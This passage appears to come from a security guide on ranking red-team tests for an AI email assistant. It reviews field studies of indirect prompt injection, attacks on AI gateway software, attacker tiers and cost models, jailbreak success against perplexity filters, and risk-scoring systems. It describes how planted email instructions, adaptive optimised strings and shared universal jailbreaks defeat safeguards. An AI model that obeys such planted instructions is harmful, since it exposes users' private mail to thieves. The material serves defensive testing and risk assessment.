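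The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), though three months is a short period to project from. Google gives the percentage without the counts, so a small number of new pages could account for the increase.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give counts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, and added some 3,300 records from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Their 3,963 search phrases produced 31,206 matches. After checking these, they confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems, on roughly one address in 100,000. An instruction could have more than one purpose:

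| Apparent purpose | Number of instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting content or personal data from AI systems | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Data theft, which the email assistant's team fears most, makes up less than 0.1% of the total. Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions themselves. Much of the activity is therefore a dispute between publishers and the companies that collect their pages, and a red team can learn little about criminals from it. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions.

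Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the instructions. For each of 100 instructions, they gave the page containing it to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. In these 5,200 runs, the models followed the planted instruction 81 times, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

The format of the page also mattered. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when the researchers had reduced the page to plain text, but in only 1.1% when they left the HTML in place. HTML probably helps because it shows that the author hid the instruction from human readers. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when the model received the server's complete response, partly because in about a quarter of those runs the input was too long and the model produced no usable answer.

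In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. A red team should therefore score what the model does, even when its answer includes a warning.

Both searches probably make attackers look cruder than they are. The researchers started from known phrases, so they mostly found attackers who use them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions directly told the model to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases were orders to do just that. A polite, well-written request to an email assistant might not match any of those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound, and the sophistication they found should be treated as a lower bound too.

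### Attacks on the software around the model

Most of the serious damage in recent incidents came from attackers who bypassed the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that leading models were hard to compromise directly, but that the software connecting them to data and other services was often easier. One example is a gateway, a program that passes requests from an organisation's applications to AI providers. It may hold the access keys for all those providers, so an attacker who breaks into it could steal them all at once.

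*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, Microsoft, August 2026) describes three break-ins. One victim was running LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. The attackers probably entered through flaws in a part of the gateway that the victim had exposed to the internet. They took access keys and a database password, used the password to copy more keys, and left themselves a way back in. They also removed other criminals' cryptocurrency mining software and installed their own.

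The second victim was running RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to use in its answers. The attackers altered it to send them any AI provider's key that a user entered. The third was running Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. The attackers probably bypassed its login, then collected secrets from neighbouring software and mined cryptocurrency.

None of these break-ins depended on persuading a model to do anything. But Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers used code tailored to each product, so they had learned how AI software stores its secrets. The code also had features typical of AI-written programs, such as tidy structure and explanatory comments, though Microsoft drew no conclusion about who or what wrote it.

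Other companies have found much the same. In June, the security company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on another LiteLLM gateway, and SiliconANGLE (2026) called the abuse itself "ordinary". Google's analysts say a criminal group planted credential-stealing code in popular software packages, including LiteLLM, in March and made money from the stolen credentials with the help of ransomware and extortion gangs.

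Some criminals resell access to AI models. Techzine reports that Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The security company Wiz ran its own decoys for 90 days, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists prompt injection as one of three main patterns, alongside running malicious code on exposed servers and stealing credentials from memory. So attackers try prompt injection against AI services, at least when it takes almost no effort.

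These companies all sell security products and have some interest in alarming their customers, but they describe similar incidents and motives. The attackers wanted credentials they could use or sell, and computing power they didn't have to pay for.

Other attackers want to copy the model. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that more than 15,000 accounts had taken part in a coordinated attempt to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT, which means training another model on its answers (The News International, *ChatGPT under attack?*, 2026). A company that develops models should probably test for this, but distillation doesn't threaten the email assistant's users.

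Attackers preferred simple methods before chatbots were common, too. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, drew on three industry case studies and argued that real attackers used simple tactics against machine learning systems while researchers concentrated on powerful algorithms. (A gradient shows how to change an input to push a model towards a chosen output, and the text strings in candidate C often come from such calculations.)

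Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They found that all the attacks researchers study could apply in practice, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would rarely have. Both papers predate the widespread use of assistants that read mail and act on it, so they are better evidence of attackers' habits than of today's targets.

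### What this evidence misses

The biggest gap for the email assistant is that neither web search covered email. Candidates A, B and C all arrive in a private mailbox, where no public archive can record them. Google's search also missed most social media and other sites that require a login or block automated visitors. Khodayari and colleagues say their search may have missed heavily disguised instructions and those in languages other than English.

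Anthropic can study only the accounts it noticed, so its data leaves out attackers nobody caught. A careful attacker may also spread the work across many accounts. Google's analysts saw attackers use software that pools accounts from several AI providers behind a single connection, along with scripts that register new accounts automatically. Because one person can use dozens of accounts and several people can share one, the 832 accounts don't necessarily belong to 832 attackers. People who run an openly available model on their own computers don't appear in any provider's records.

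Decoy servers have a different bias. They attract people who scan the internet for anything exposed, but someone who wants one particular executive's email has no reason to visit them.

Some attacks have also not been seen because they have not yet been worth the effort. Google's researchers say attacks on the web are unsophisticated partly because planted instructions used to be difficult to write and AI systems often failed to carry them out reliably. They expect this to change as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work. An assistant that can send email is more useful to a thief than one that can only summarise it, so the attacks seen so far may understate future risk.

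How much a lack of sightings should reassure the team depends on how likely a sighting was. Let p be the team's initial estimate of the probability that attackers are using a method, and d the probability that public evidence would have appeared if they were. If no evidence has appeared, the new estimate is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Finding no evidence that attackers use a method means more when their use would be easy to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team starts with a 30% estimate that attackers use a particular method. If the method leaves traces on public web pages, the chance of finding evidence of its use (d) might be 90%, and finding nothing would reduce the estimate to about 4%. If attackers would use the method only in private mailboxes, d might be 20%, and the estimate would fall only to about 26%.

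### What it implies for the email assistant

Candidate A, the copied hidden instruction, has the most support of the three prompt-based attacks. People already plant such instructions and reuse a few templates, so the team can cover the common ones with little effort. It should send each one as both plain text and HTML, because Khodayari and colleagues found that the format changes the result.

Even low success rates are a concern, because an attacker can easily email many people. If the 0.6% rate for closed commercial models held for the assistant, an attacker who wrote to 1,000 users would succeed with about six of them. The rate may well not hold, because the researchers tested summaries and many of the planted instructions asked for something harmless, whereas a model has more reason to refuse to forward private mail. But a few dozen failed attempts would not show that the assistant's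 rate is lower. The team would need about 500 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.6%.

Candidate D, the stolen credential, has the strongest evidence of real harm. Attackers have repeatedly stolen credentials from AI software using conventional methods. However, many of those credentials gave access to AI providers and cloud services rather than a user's mailbox, and the victims had often left a service exposed to the internet. The team should therefore find out early where the assistant keeps its credential and whether an outsider can reach the software that holds it. This check is much less work than a full test and will largely determine whether a full test is worthwhile.

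Candidate C, the optimised string, has the least support. No attacker in these incidents used one, and Apruzzese and colleagues would not have expected them to. The web searches add little here, since a gibberish string contains none of the search phrases. C belongs low on the list mainly because attackers have been getting what they want by easier means.

Candidate B, the hidden instruction tailored to this assistant, has the least evidence for or against it. Neither web search found such a campaign, but neither would have detected a tailored email. The break-ins that Microsoft investigated show that some attackers will study a particular AI product when there is money in it, and models have made that work cheaper. Whether anyone would do the same for this assistant depends on how many attempts they would get, what each would cost and what a stolen mailbox is worth.

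## Modelling what an attacker can do and afford

No attacker is publicly known to have used anything like candidate B, the hidden instruction tailored to the email assistant. The team can still work out who could carry out such an attack and whether it would be worth doing by writing a **threat model**, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what they can spend.

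Wang and colleagues, who wrote their roadmap at the company Scale AI, list questions that a realistic threat model has to address. Here they are with plausible answers for a thief who wants the mail of the assistant's users:

| Question | Answer for the mail thief |
|---|---|
| Is the user hostile, or an outsider? | An outsider, and the user is the victim |
| What should the system be made to do? | Send private mail to a stranger |
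| What does the attacker gain? | Passwords to sell, or contacts to defraud |
| How many attackers are there, and with what computing power? | Perhaps thousands, mostly with a laptop |
| Do they know which model they face? | They know the product and may guess the model |
| How much of the model can they reach? | Only what incoming mail reaches |
| Can they probe it repeatedly? | Yes, if they open an account of their own |

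The team's model of the attacker should also include their skill, how much they can spend on things other than computing, and what happens if they get caught. Getting caught could mean prison for an employee who steals mail, but only the loss of a free account for an anonymous thief abroad.

### Two rules about access

Wang and colleagues propose that people testing chatbots should assume that an outsider has a limited number of queries, and that anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it a little further). A few rounds of fine-tuning are generally enough to break a model's safeguards.

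The first rule excludes attacks that need thousands of openly hostile queries. Under the second, an elaborate jailbreak of a downloadable model is a poor guide to misuse. Wang and colleagues make one exception, for developers that plan to keep their weights private. These developers may still want testers to use the weights, because the testers can then search for weaknesses harder than any outsider could.

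The rule about limited queries needs adjusting for the email assistant. A thief who uses candidate A, the copied hidden instruction, has no account with the provider that could be banned. They can make 1,000 attempts by sending one message to each of 1,000 users, limited mainly by spam filters. A thief who uses candidate B needs an account for rehearsals, but they rehearse only on their own mailbox, so there is no victim to complain. The team should therefore set separate limits for rehearsals and for messages to victims.

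Wang and colleagues also recommend that chatbot testers prioritise whole conversations over single messages, because models trained to resist one hostile message often fail to resist a series of them. This matters less for the mail thief, who can send a second email but normally can't see how the assistant responded to the first.

### Turning a budget into numbers

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much the attacker may alter each image. Text has no equally obvious measure of change. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposed limiting how far a jailbreak departs from natural text, and counting the computation needed to produce it.

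To measure naturalness, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) in a collection of a trillion tokens. If C stands for these counts, the estimated probability that one token follows another is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The **perplexity** of an eight-token stretch, which contains seven pairs, is then

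$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Rare pairs of tokens raise a text's bigram perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues rejected any prompt containing a stretch with a perplexity above 38,276, a lenient limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

They then tried five published attacks on ten openly available models, using 300 harmful requests. They ran each attack in its original form without the limit, and again as an **adaptive attack**, meaning one revised against the particular defence it faces. The average success rates per request were:

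| Attack | What it adds or changes | Original, no limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | An optimised string inside a hand-written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | An optimised string | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model's rewording of the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fluent text after the request | 10% | 10% |

The limit stopped PRS and GCG almost completely, but after the researchers adapted them, both attacks again outperformed the three designed to read naturally. A team would therefore be wrong to drop candidate C, the optimised text string, just because a filter catches gibberish.

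The study's own history suggests that such estimates can understate what attackers can do when the testers' attacks are weak. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an abstract for a 2024 workshop, reported that even the best adapted attacks struggled to exceed a 40% success rate against safety-trained models. The final version, published in 2025, reported 82% for PRS. Boreiko and colleagues mention that their first adaptations were weaker and that they improved them after talking to PRS's inventors, which probably explains much of the difference.

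Computing cost was also a weak constraint. Against Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, the median adapted PRS attack took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, about 50% more than without the filter. If a rented processor performed 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $3 an hour (both figures are invented), the attack would take about nine minutes and cost less than 50 cents. For a model 100 times larger, it might cost $50, which a serious attacker could still afford.

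A stricter filter, which let through only 95% of ordinary text, limited PRS to a success rate of about 25% on the same model, but few providers would accept rejecting 5% of legitimate text. The filter's results also depend heavily on language. Even the lenient version rejected 69% of the harmful requests when they were translated into Finnish and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in English, although plain Finnish is natural text for a Finnish attacker to write.

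Natural wording limits an attacker only if a filter or a person checks for it. An attacker who hides text from the human reader of an email has no reason to make it sound natural unless a filter checks it. The ten models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is more useful now than the percentages.

### Whether an attack is worth trying

An attacker who cares about money should try a variant if its chance of success p, multiplied by the gain G, exceeds the cost of an attempt c:

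$$pG > c$$

If a stolen mailbox is worth $100 to the thief and an attempt succeeds 2% of the time (both figures are invented), an attempt is worth making if it costs less than $2.

Most attackers can try more than once, which an average success rate tends to hide. Wang and colleagues point out that a team with one brilliant jailbreak can report a 100% failure rate for the model, or 1% if it also tries 99 that don't work. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases. What the attacker cares about is the chance of at least one success before the attempts run out. With 50 independent attempts at 2% each, that is

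$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Now suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 10% chance of a permanent ban. After any attempt, the attacker has succeeded with probability 2%, been banned with probability 9.8%, or can try again with probability 88.2%. The chance of success within 50 attempts falls to

$$0.02 \times \frac{1 - 0.882^{50}}{1 - 0.882} \approx 0.17$$

The attacker makes eight or nine attempts on average before the attack succeeds or fails. Raising the limit from 50 attempts to 5,000 would make almost no difference.

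This assumes the attacker can't come back. If they can replace a banned account at a price A, and b is the chance of a ban after a failure, another attempt is worth making when

$$pG > c + (1-p)bA$$

With the $100 mailbox and 50-cent attempts, the thief profits as long as a new account costs less than about $15. Buying about three replacements, on average, restores the 64%. Google's analysts have already seen attackers register accounts automatically, so the team should find out what a new account costs before it relies on bans. An identity check at sign-up might protect users more than quicker detection.

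The 64% is also correct only if the attempts are independent, and fifty rewordings of one template would not be. A thief preparing candidate B learns from each failure, so they are more likely to succeed than someone making independent attempts.

### Sorting attackers into tiers

A team can't write a separate threat model for every possible attacker, so it helps to have a few standard ones. RAND, an American research organisation, set out five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC) in a 2024 report on the theft of model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse them for the theft of research ideas:

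| Tier | People | Time | Budget up to | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or inside access |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
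| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The tiers describe operations, so the same group can appear in two of them. A skilled group may count as OC2 when it sends the same attack to everybody and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. Each tier includes everything the tiers below it can do. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in several ways. An insider has far less money than a criminal gang but much better access, and both are in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment.

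RAND's researchers asked experts how feasible each method of theft was for each tier of attacker. Of the 38 methods in the 2024 report, eight were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found several methods that even OC1 could use, including using exposed credentials, exploiting misconfigured systems and social engineering. These methods require little skill because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

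Tiers also let a team state what a product should withstand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by writing down the requirements their safeguards must meet, ideally including the threat actors and assumptions. The email team might write, "An OC2 attacker with no inside access cannot make the assistant send a user's private mail to a stranger." That requirement is specific enough to test, unlike a promise that the assistant is secure against everyone.

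RAND's 2024 ratings leave out prompt injection unless it leads to running code, so the team has to place A, B and C itself. A reasonable attempt is:

| Candidate | Lowest tier that could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: copied hidden instruction | OC1 | It takes an email address and a published example |
| B: tailored hidden instruction | OC2, or OC1 with AI help | Rehearsal takes a capable person days or weeks |
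| C: optimised string | OC2 | Computing is cheap, but the string has to work on a model the attacker can't inspect |
| D: stolen credential | OC1 if exposed, otherwise OC3 or higher | It depends on where the product keeps the credential |

A requirement to withstand OC2 therefore keeps all four on the list, except for the harder versions of D. The tiers show who could carry out an attack but are little help in predicting which attack they would choose. They do suggest splitting candidate D in two, because the early check for an exposed credential covers the weakest attackers, while a test that imitates a dishonest employee needs a different threat model and probably different testers.

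### From effort to expected harm

To decide whether safeguards are good enough, a developer also needs to know how many people will try to get past them and how much damage a success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine these. A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This person does not fit well on RAND's single scale, because they have more money than OC2 allows and less expertise than OC1.

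The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many each person has completed against the hours they spent evading safeguards. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with the unprotected assistant's answer.

Red teamers keep their accounts when they would otherwise be banned, because repeated lockouts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer instead adds the delay a ban would have caused to their total time. A second team measures that delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

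The next step converts hours into harm. Let a be the expected number of serious attempts a year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected annual harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

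Safeguards reduce p(t) by using up the attacker's time. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a success does $50 million of damage, and half the attackers give up after four weeks and half after twenty. Suppose too that every week of useful help takes another week of jailbreaking, so that a twenty-week attacker gets only as far as an unprotected assistant would have taken them in ten. With invented success rates, the results are:

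| Situation | Success after four weeks | Success after twenty weeks | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | $5 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 10% | $27.5 million |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 4% | $10 million |

The protected assistant adds $5 million a year, compared with $22.5 million for the unprotected one.

Under this way of counting, finding one **universal jailbreak** is much more valuable than finding several jailbreaks that each unlock a single answer. A universal jailbreak turns any harmful question into one that the model will answer as if it had no safeguards. Once an attacker has it, further requests take almost no extra time, and the risk moves back towards the unprotected figure. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for raising the estimated risk, which gives the contractors a reason to look for universal jailbreaks.

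Near-duplicates are also useful here. If red teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer has few chances to measure how well its patches work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak found and giving them to different red teamers, which makes the measurement less noisy.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the safety case, notes that new ways round the safeguards will emerge after release and that more people will try them. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because the novices they modelled need weeks or months to do serious harm. They assume the developer can respond within one month.

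They call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, although an easier attack would presumably attract more people. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. This is true of the email assistant, where one forwarded message could contain a password. The team can still multiply attempts by success rate and damage, but it should count messages instead of weeks of work.

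### What can make these estimates wrong

A threat model for one attack can easily leave out the attackers' alternatives. Attackers might never use candidate C, even if it comfortably passes the test of pG > c, because candidate A earns the same money for less work. If the developer blocks A, some thieves will move to B, C or D, and the fix will prevent less harm than the team expected. The team should ask what each attacker would do after a fix, and retest the remaining route that takes the least work.

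Estimates of an attacker's skill become outdated especially quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the most advanced systems it had tested could complete software tasks that take a human expert over an hour, and models have improved since. Computer Weekly reported the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, a rate that would nearly triple it in a year. Among the accounts Anthropic banned, skill was only weakly related to risk, which suggests that AI assistance already matters in practice. A budget of $1,000 now buys much of the expertise that separated OC2 from OC1, so when the team imitates an amateur attacker, it should allow the use of a capable model.

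Attackers can also share what they find. If an expert spends 200 hours on a jailbreak and 5,000 people use it (invented numbers), that is less than two and a half minutes of work per user. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting red teamers search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. For the email assistant, sharing can make candidate B like candidate A overnight. A professional may need weeks to tailor the instruction, but every user has the same assistant, so anyone can copy the wording once somebody posts it. The developer can limit the damage by patching quickly, but only if it sees the post too.

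For catastrophic harm, ranking attacks by how many people could carry them out may be badly misleading. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a 0.1% chance of doing $100,000 of damage, and one expert group has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 million from the amateurs and $100 million from the group. These numbers are invented, but no plausible error in the amateurs' figures would make up a hundredfold difference. To deal with experts, Clymer and colleagues have the developer argue separately that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices. That claim depends on expert judgement about what the model can do, and the red team's curves would not reveal an error in that judgement.

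The most capable attackers are the hardest to model. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimating what such attacks cost doesn't help much either, because a flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it again for far less.

The importance of this to the email team depends on its customers. A thief after mailboxes worth $100 each will rarely operate above OC2. If the company sells the same assistant to a foreign ministry, one mailbox could justify an OC4 operation, and the versions of candidate D that were too expensive for a thief belong back on the list.

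## Scoring and ranking candidate attacks by risk

The email team now has a view of who might attack the assistant and what they could afford. To rank its four candidates, it can turn those judgements into numbers and multiply them:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{weakness exists}) \times P(\text{someone uses it}) \times \text{damage}$$

The second probability assumes that the weakness exists, and the damage is the expected loss if someone does use it. Here are invented figures for the assistant's first year, with money in thousands of dollars:

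| Candidate | Weakness exists | Someone uses it | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied hidden instruction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 900 |
| D: stolen credential | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 600 |
| B: tailored hidden instruction | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 200 |
| C: optimised string | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 10 |

A's weakness is almost certain to exist, because even good models occasionally follow a planted instruction. B's 0.2 covers only weaknesses that copied instructions would miss, so that the team doesn't count the same weakness twice. B does more damage because someone who tailors an instruction will probably pick valuable mailboxes, and D does more because a stolen credential opens the whole mailbox. C ranks last almost entirely because hardly anyone would bother with it.

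In this example, the 900 for A is an average over a 45% chance of costing $2 million and a 55% chance of costing nothing. The table also ranks risks rather than tests, and testing the biggest risk may not be worthwhile if the team already knows what the result will be.

### When adding works better than multiplying

Multiplying the factors makes the risk zero if any factor is zero. This is right for a forecast, because an attack that nobody uses does no damage. When Anthropic scored the 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, however, Guru and colleagues wanted to know which attackers and techniques most deserved defenders' attention, so their AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) adds its components instead of multiplying them.

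They give two scenarios in which multiplying the three components would hide something important. In one, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself while experimenting with a coding agent. The product would be zero because the user has no hostile intent, but the model has created something dangerous. In the other, a user with obvious malicious intent builds working malware, and Anthropic has no evidence that anyone has deployed it. The product would again be zero, because there is no known victim. If the components were 0, 30 and 30 (invented figures), adding them would give 60.

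Guru and colleagues acknowledge that when the factors are added, the score measures concern and no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed. Adding still seems sensible for a queue of cases that have already happened, because a zero there often means investigators don't know something yet.

It would be a poor trade for the email team. Suppose the team rescales each factor in its table to a 0–10 scale and adds them. A gets 19, D gets 18, B gets 14.5 and C gets 10.1. The order is the same, but C's score is more than half of A's, even though its expected loss is about 1% of A's. A team that divided its time in proportion to these scores would spend far too much time on C.

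### Scoring the request apart from the response

The damage from misuse depends on what the model provided and what the user wanted it for. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI scores the two separately. Graders judge how harmful the request is before they read the response, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when the answer is harmless.

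The graders then judge the response by what the user would still have to do. Someone who gets an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to point it at a target. The two scores together determine whether the finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if they named a target.

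Graders score whole conversations because attackers split a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. Graders also ignore the attackers' cover stories, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had openly available weights, produced such a response to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

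These percentages don't show how many of the failures were critical. Each prompt was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models the way attackers use them, as agents that write and run code. The gap between models still matters for the damage estimate, because a jailbreak of a closed model adds less harm than its output suggests if an attacker can get the same help from an open one.

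The email team would have to adapt the method, because the team's user is the victim and only asks for a summary. The graders should score the planted instruction instead of the user's request. An instruction to end the summary with a joke exploits the same weakness as one to forward the user's password reset emails, but only the second is worth much to a thief.

### Most known software flaws go unused

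The chance that someone will use the weakness is usually the hardest figure in the product to estimate. There is much more evidence on this for ordinary software, and it suggests that the chance is low for most flaws. Publicly known flaws get a number in a shared list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck newly identified 495 flaws as exploited in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Some attacks on recently published flaws will come to light later, so the ratio may understate their eventual use.

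Attackers ignore most software flaws, even when exploit code already exists. According to CIO Dive, VulnCheck tracked exploits for about 10,500 CVEs in 2025, but attackers used less than 1% of software vulnerabilities. Much of the AI-written exploit code didn't work. Attackers also rarely exploit flaws that AI helped to find. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of only 14 out of 1,061. A red team that treats every published jailbreak as a likely attack is probably making a mistake that software security teams have spent years correcting.

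The share depends on the definition. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, including old ones. Even that is only about 4% of all published CVEs.

For years, many organisations chose which flaws to patch by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that patching everything scored 7.0 or higher means acting on more than half of all published flaws.

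The **Exploit Prediction Scoring System** (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, and ranks the flaw against others by percentile. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.5% chance of exploitation and is at the 95th percentile, so 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited.

Version 5 of EPSS, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs. It scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The previous version scored 0.514. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells services based on it, but the improvement over guessing is too large for this commercial interest to matter much.

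A 30-day forecast needs converting before it goes into a yearly product. If a flaw had a constant 2% chance of exploitation in each period, the chance over twelve periods would be

$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 0.22$$

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). By 30 November 2026 it had 1,807, according to 0dayNews' *KEV catalog comparison*, or about 0.6% of the flaws that EPSS covers. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025.

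CISA's list omits many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

EPSS scores also don't always match CISA's list. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* shows that in late September half of the list's entries had an EPSS score of at least 0.5, but about a quarter scored below 0.1. Some low scores are to be expected, because attackers may have lost interest in flaws they exploited years ago, though the mismatch is still a reason to use both.

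In June, CISA (2026) told US federal agencies to prioritise patches based on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* notes that agencies no longer have to prioritise by CVSS severity scores.

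The email team can ask the same questions about its candidates without a database. Candidate A is high risk on the first three because anyone can email a user, people already plant such instructions, and sending a thousand copies takes no more skill than sending one.

### Too few incidents for an AI equivalent

EPSS depends on a list of flaws with fixed identifiers and a large record of which ones attackers used, and prompt-based attacks have neither. Nobody has settled whether two wordings of a jailbreak are one flaw or two, and many jailbreaks never reach a shared record. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* explains that publishing a powerful jailbreak may help criminals, while developers often provide no clear way to report one privately, so its authors had to rely on personal contacts.

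The small number of incidents is a bigger obstacle. Even VulnCheck's data, with 14 exploited flaws out of 1,061, leaves a wide 95% interval for the share exploited, from roughly 0.7% to 2.2%. MITRE's ATLAS has too few case studies to rank techniques by how often attackers use them, let alone to give each one a useful probability.

Ordinary flaws in AI software are an exception, because they have CVE numbers and therefore EPSS scores. Garrity lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products from the first half of 2026, including some in gateways, agents and model-building tools. The email team can already look up scores for the components around candidate D's credential. It would have to adjust them for its own product, since EPSS doesn't account for whether a particular company has exposed the component to the internet.

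A large AI provider could probably build a private version for prompt-based attacks. It sees millions of conversations, so it could record which attack families appear each month and test whether last month's signs predict this month's attacks. The results would leave out attacks the provider failed to detect, but would still be a better basis for the middle factor than a guess.

### Severity scores made for AI

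Several groups have started with severity instead, which needs less data. OWASP released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for the threat, the defences in place and ten factors that make AI agents riskier. OWASP applies the method to ten broad risks, with misuse of an agent's tools at the top. An organisation can use these scores to compare kinds of risk, but they give a red team little help in choosing between two ways of misusing the same tool.

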